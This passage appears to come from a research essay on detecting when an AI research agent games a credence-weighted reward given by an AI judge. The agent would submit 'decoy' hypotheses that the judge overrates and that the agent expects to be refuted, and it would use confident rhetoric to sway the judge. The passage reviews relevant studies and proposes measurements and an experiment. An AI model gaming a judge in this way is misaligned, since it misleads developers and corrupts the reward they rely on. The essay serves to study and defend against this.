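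The frog agent shows a larger gap in the criterion. The judge overrated the parasite hypothesis before the agent wrote anything, so refuting it counts as worthwhile under the criterion. The refutation had some value, but not enough to justify several hundred dissections when the agent already knew the probable result. So the developer needs to know what the agent expected as well as what the judge believed.

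### Four measurements

The first measurement is the judge's forecast of the experiment before it sees the rival, which commit-first judging would already provide. Suppose again that the dissections would turn up many parasites with probability 0.05 if run-off is the cause and 0.9 if the parasite is. A judge with credence q in the parasite should forecast many parasites with probability

0.05 + 0.85q

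If the judge puts the chance of finding parasites at 39% before reading the agent's text, it already gave the parasite hypothesis a credence of about 0.4. An estimate of 7% implies a credence of about 0.02, so any large increase after reading came from the agent's text. This inference can be wrong if the judge thinks parasites are common but harmless, because it would then expect to find them even if it doubted the hypothesis.

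Asking for the forecast first may also affect the later answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that asking two models for likelihoods first changed the other probabilities they gave, but the order didn't have this effect on people. A developer can avoid this by giving the rival to one copy of the judge and getting the forecast from another copy that hasn't seen the rival.

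For the second measurement, another model restates the rival in neutral words and the judge scores it again. A study of paper reviews suggests that the two scores will differ. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and a hedged one, and checked that the content stayed nearly the same. All six language models that reviewed the papers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7 depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

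Hedging seems to have affected scores more than confident wording did. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions clearly above them. So neutral wording could also help an honest agent that states its doubts.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task and the kind of rewording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reframing evidence and novelty moved scores most, while other changes had weaker or less stable effects. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered their scores but didn't reliably make them less sensitive to rhetoric. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which a piece of reasoning went wrong, and paraphrasing that step didn't detectably change their accuracy.

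The developer also has to allow for noise. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had the same paper reviewed repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.2 points out of ten, depending on the reviewer. The average difference between the confident and hedged versions was at most 0.8. A drop in credence when one rival is restated is therefore weak evidence, and an average over many rivals is much better. *JudgeSense* (2026) handles this by comparing the effect of rewording a judge's prompt with the effect of repeating the same prompt.

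Some differences between the judge's credences are suspicious whether or not the hypotheses are true. "A flatworm causes the deformities by burrowing into the limb buds" can't be more probable than "A flatworm causes the deformities", because the first claim includes the second. If the judge rates the longer version higher, and the extra words contain no new evidence, the added detail has wrongly raised its credence. The developer could base the reward on the lower of the two credences under linear weighting, or train the judge on such pairs. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores also made them less sensitive to other kinds of rewording.

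The third measurement compares the agent's rivals with rivals that someone else wrote and that the judge rated equally plausible. If the agent's rivals survive testing less often, the agent is somehow submitting the ones that the judge overrates. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the nearest precedent. In that study, 43 researchers carried out 24 research ideas from a language model and 19 from human experts, spending about 100 hours on each. Reviewers had scored the ideas for expected effectiveness beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The average score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 out of ten for the model's ideas and stayed at 4.8 for the human ideas.

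Nobody had rewarded the model for impressing the reviewers, but selection alone could have left overrated ideas at the top. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and a model ranked them. The model's ideas also started with higher scores, and high scores tend to fall on a second assessment, so part of the drop would probably have happened whoever wrote them. Comparing rivals of equal credence removes most of this problem. If 40% of the rivals from the other source survive but only 20% of the agent's do, the developer needs about 80 rivals from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

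Finally, the agent records its own forecast before the test. An agent that gives the parasite a probability of 0.02 when the judge gives it 0.4 expected the refutation. The developer can reward the forecast using a proper scoring rule, separately from the other rewards. As a check, a fresh copy of the model could read the agent's files and make its own forecast.

| Measurement | The agent's wording created the belief | The judge already held the belief, and the agent knew better | The judge already held the belief, and so did the agent |
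|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's forecast before reading the rival | Gives the rival's prediction little chance | Gives it a real chance | Gives it a real chance |
| Credence after neutral restatement | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Survival, compared with independent rivals of equal credence | Lower | Lower | About the same |
| Agent's own forecast | Usually low | Low | Close to the judge's |

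The frog agent belongs in the middle column. Neutral wording would not have exposed it, but its forecast would have.

### Ten refutations in a row

Suppose the judge gives ten of an agent's rivals a credence of 0.4 each and the tests refute all ten. If 0.4 was right and the rivals are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. That is good evidence that 0.4 was too high for these rivals. It isn't evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because the judge may overrate everyone's rivals.

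Both models and people are often miscalibrated even when no one is trying to fool them. Igoe and colleagues found that frontier models gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low. Telling the models that half the hypotheses were true improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Human forecasters can err in the other direction. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people overestimated treatment effects on average. Expertise in the field didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and more confident forecasters did worse.

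If independently written rivals that the judge scores at 0.4 survive only 10% of the time, the chance of ten straight refutations is 35%, and the agent's record is unremarkable. If they survive 40% of the time, as the judge predicts, the problem is in how this agent chooses or presents its rivals. Even then, the agent may only have kept the drafts that the judge scored highest, without intending them to fail.

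The 0.6% figure also holds only if the developer chose the ten rivals in advance. An honest agent that submits 1,000 rivals, each with a 0.4 chance of passing its test, should produce a run of ten refutations two or three times by luck. If the ten are versions of one hypothesis and must all pass or all fail, the chance that all ten fail is 60%.

A developer can use all the data instead of waiting for runs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to the change in a belief, Δb, against the belief b that came before it:

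Δb = β₀ + β₁b

For a judge that updates by Bayes' rule, the slope β₁ should be zero, because the direction of its updates should be unpredictable. He et al. looked for positive slopes, which mean that a model's reasoning tends to strengthen its initial belief, and found them in many models. Positive slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts.

Decoys would produce a negative slope. If every rival ends at zero, Δb is −b and the slope is −1. If a fixed share of the rivals at each level of credence are decoys and the judge is right about the rest, the slope is minus that share, so a slope of −0.3 suggests 30% decoys. But an overconfident or noisy judge also produces a negative slope, so the developer still has to compare the result with the slope for independent authors.

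### Credences that an agent states for itself

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) already record what an agent believes before each test. Their agent, built on GPT-5.5, investigated why a computer model of atomic forces favours particular crystal structures. It had to enter each hypothesis in a permanent log with a starting credence, and could change that credence only by attaching evidence it certified as sound. It could declare a hypothesis supported at a credence of 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

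Across three research questions, with 10 to 20 hypotheses each, the starting credences of the supported and refuted hypotheses largely overlapped. Their final credences separated cleanly, though the thresholds guaranteed much of that. The overlap is roughly what we should expect from rivals proposed in good faith, because the agent mostly couldn't tell in advance which hypotheses would fail. In one case, it gave a textbook explanation a credence of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. A refined version went from 0.58 to 0.18. In the log, the agent gave both about even odds, and refuting them led it towards an exception that it kept in its final rule. Without the log, they might look like decoys, since both were plausible and failed.

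Every hypothesis that started with a credence above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high credences only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. Some of their other results favour the first explanation. The agent gave hypotheses it invented from scratch an average credence of 0.35, and those it merged from earlier hypotheses an average of 0.81, and it could merge only hypotheses that already had a verdict or some evidence. But the same agent proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and certified the evidence, so the second explanation remains possible. Independent tests of the high-credence hypotheses would help to decide between the two.

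Nobody rewarded this agent for refutations, so the study is only a baseline. An agent that had learned to write decoys should instead assign low credences to rivals that a separate judge rates highly.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The direct test is to train an agent on a credence-weighted reward where every claim has a known answer, and watch what happens to its rivals. Fully tabulated domains make this possible without a laboratory. The benchmark that Igoe and colleagues built looks suitable. It has about 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true, each with its related results. (The design below is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run it.)

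1. In each round the agent receives 20 hypotheses with their related results, and submits one as a rival.
2. The judge reads the rival and gives it a credence q.
3. The benchmark shows whether the rival is true. The agent earns q if it is false and nothing if it is true.
4. At regular intervals, the developer compares the judge's average credence with the share of submitted rivals that are true.

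This leaves out the favoured hypothesis and the choice of experiment but keeps the incentive to write decoys. With 2,000 rivals at each check, the estimated share of true rivals would be accurate to within about two percentage points. If the agent learns to write decoys, that share should fall while the judge's credence in the rivals holds steady or rises.

Four versions of the run would separate the causes. In two, the judge sees each hypothesis only in the benchmark's fixed wording, and in the other two, the agent may add a supporting paragraph. In one version of each pair, the agent sees the same results as the judge, and in the other it sees more. A gap that appears only with the added paragraph comes from the agent's writing, and one that appears only with the extra results comes from its private knowledge. Comparing the agent's rivals with independent ones takes almost no extra work,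 because the judge can rate the other hypotheses in the benchmark and the developer can draw some that the judge rated equally likely. The agent would also record a forecast for each rival, which would not affect its reward.

The first view would gain support if a gap appeared with an ordinary judge but not with a better one. Igoe and colleagues have released models trained to state accurate probabilities, which could serve as the better judge. The judge should be tested in a field it wasn't trained on, since a judge of new research would work under that condition. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't.

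To test the second view, the developer would let the judge learn from the results during training. If the view is right, the gap will open, then close, and stay closed when the agent moves to other genes or drugs. Honest rivals must still earn a reasonable reward, since a judge that distrusts everything would also close the gap.

If the gap remains after both remedies, but independent rivals of equal credence turn out true about as often as the judge expects, then the problem comes from letting the agent choose. That would favour the third view.

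The strongest support for the fourth view would be a gap that persists under neutral wording, together with forecasts showing that the agent knew its rivals were false. The judge's mistakes would then be real, and the agent would be withholding the corrections. A further run that rewarded claims with T − q could show whether the agent reports the same mistakes when it no longer has to disguise them as open questions.

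The runs should continue well after the reward levels off, because the harm from optimising against a judge may appear only late. If no gap has appeared by then, even for agents that see more than the judge, the incentive is weaker in practice than calculated. One likely reason would be that the agents are not much better than the judge at predicting which rivals will fail. Their forecasts would show whether this is true.
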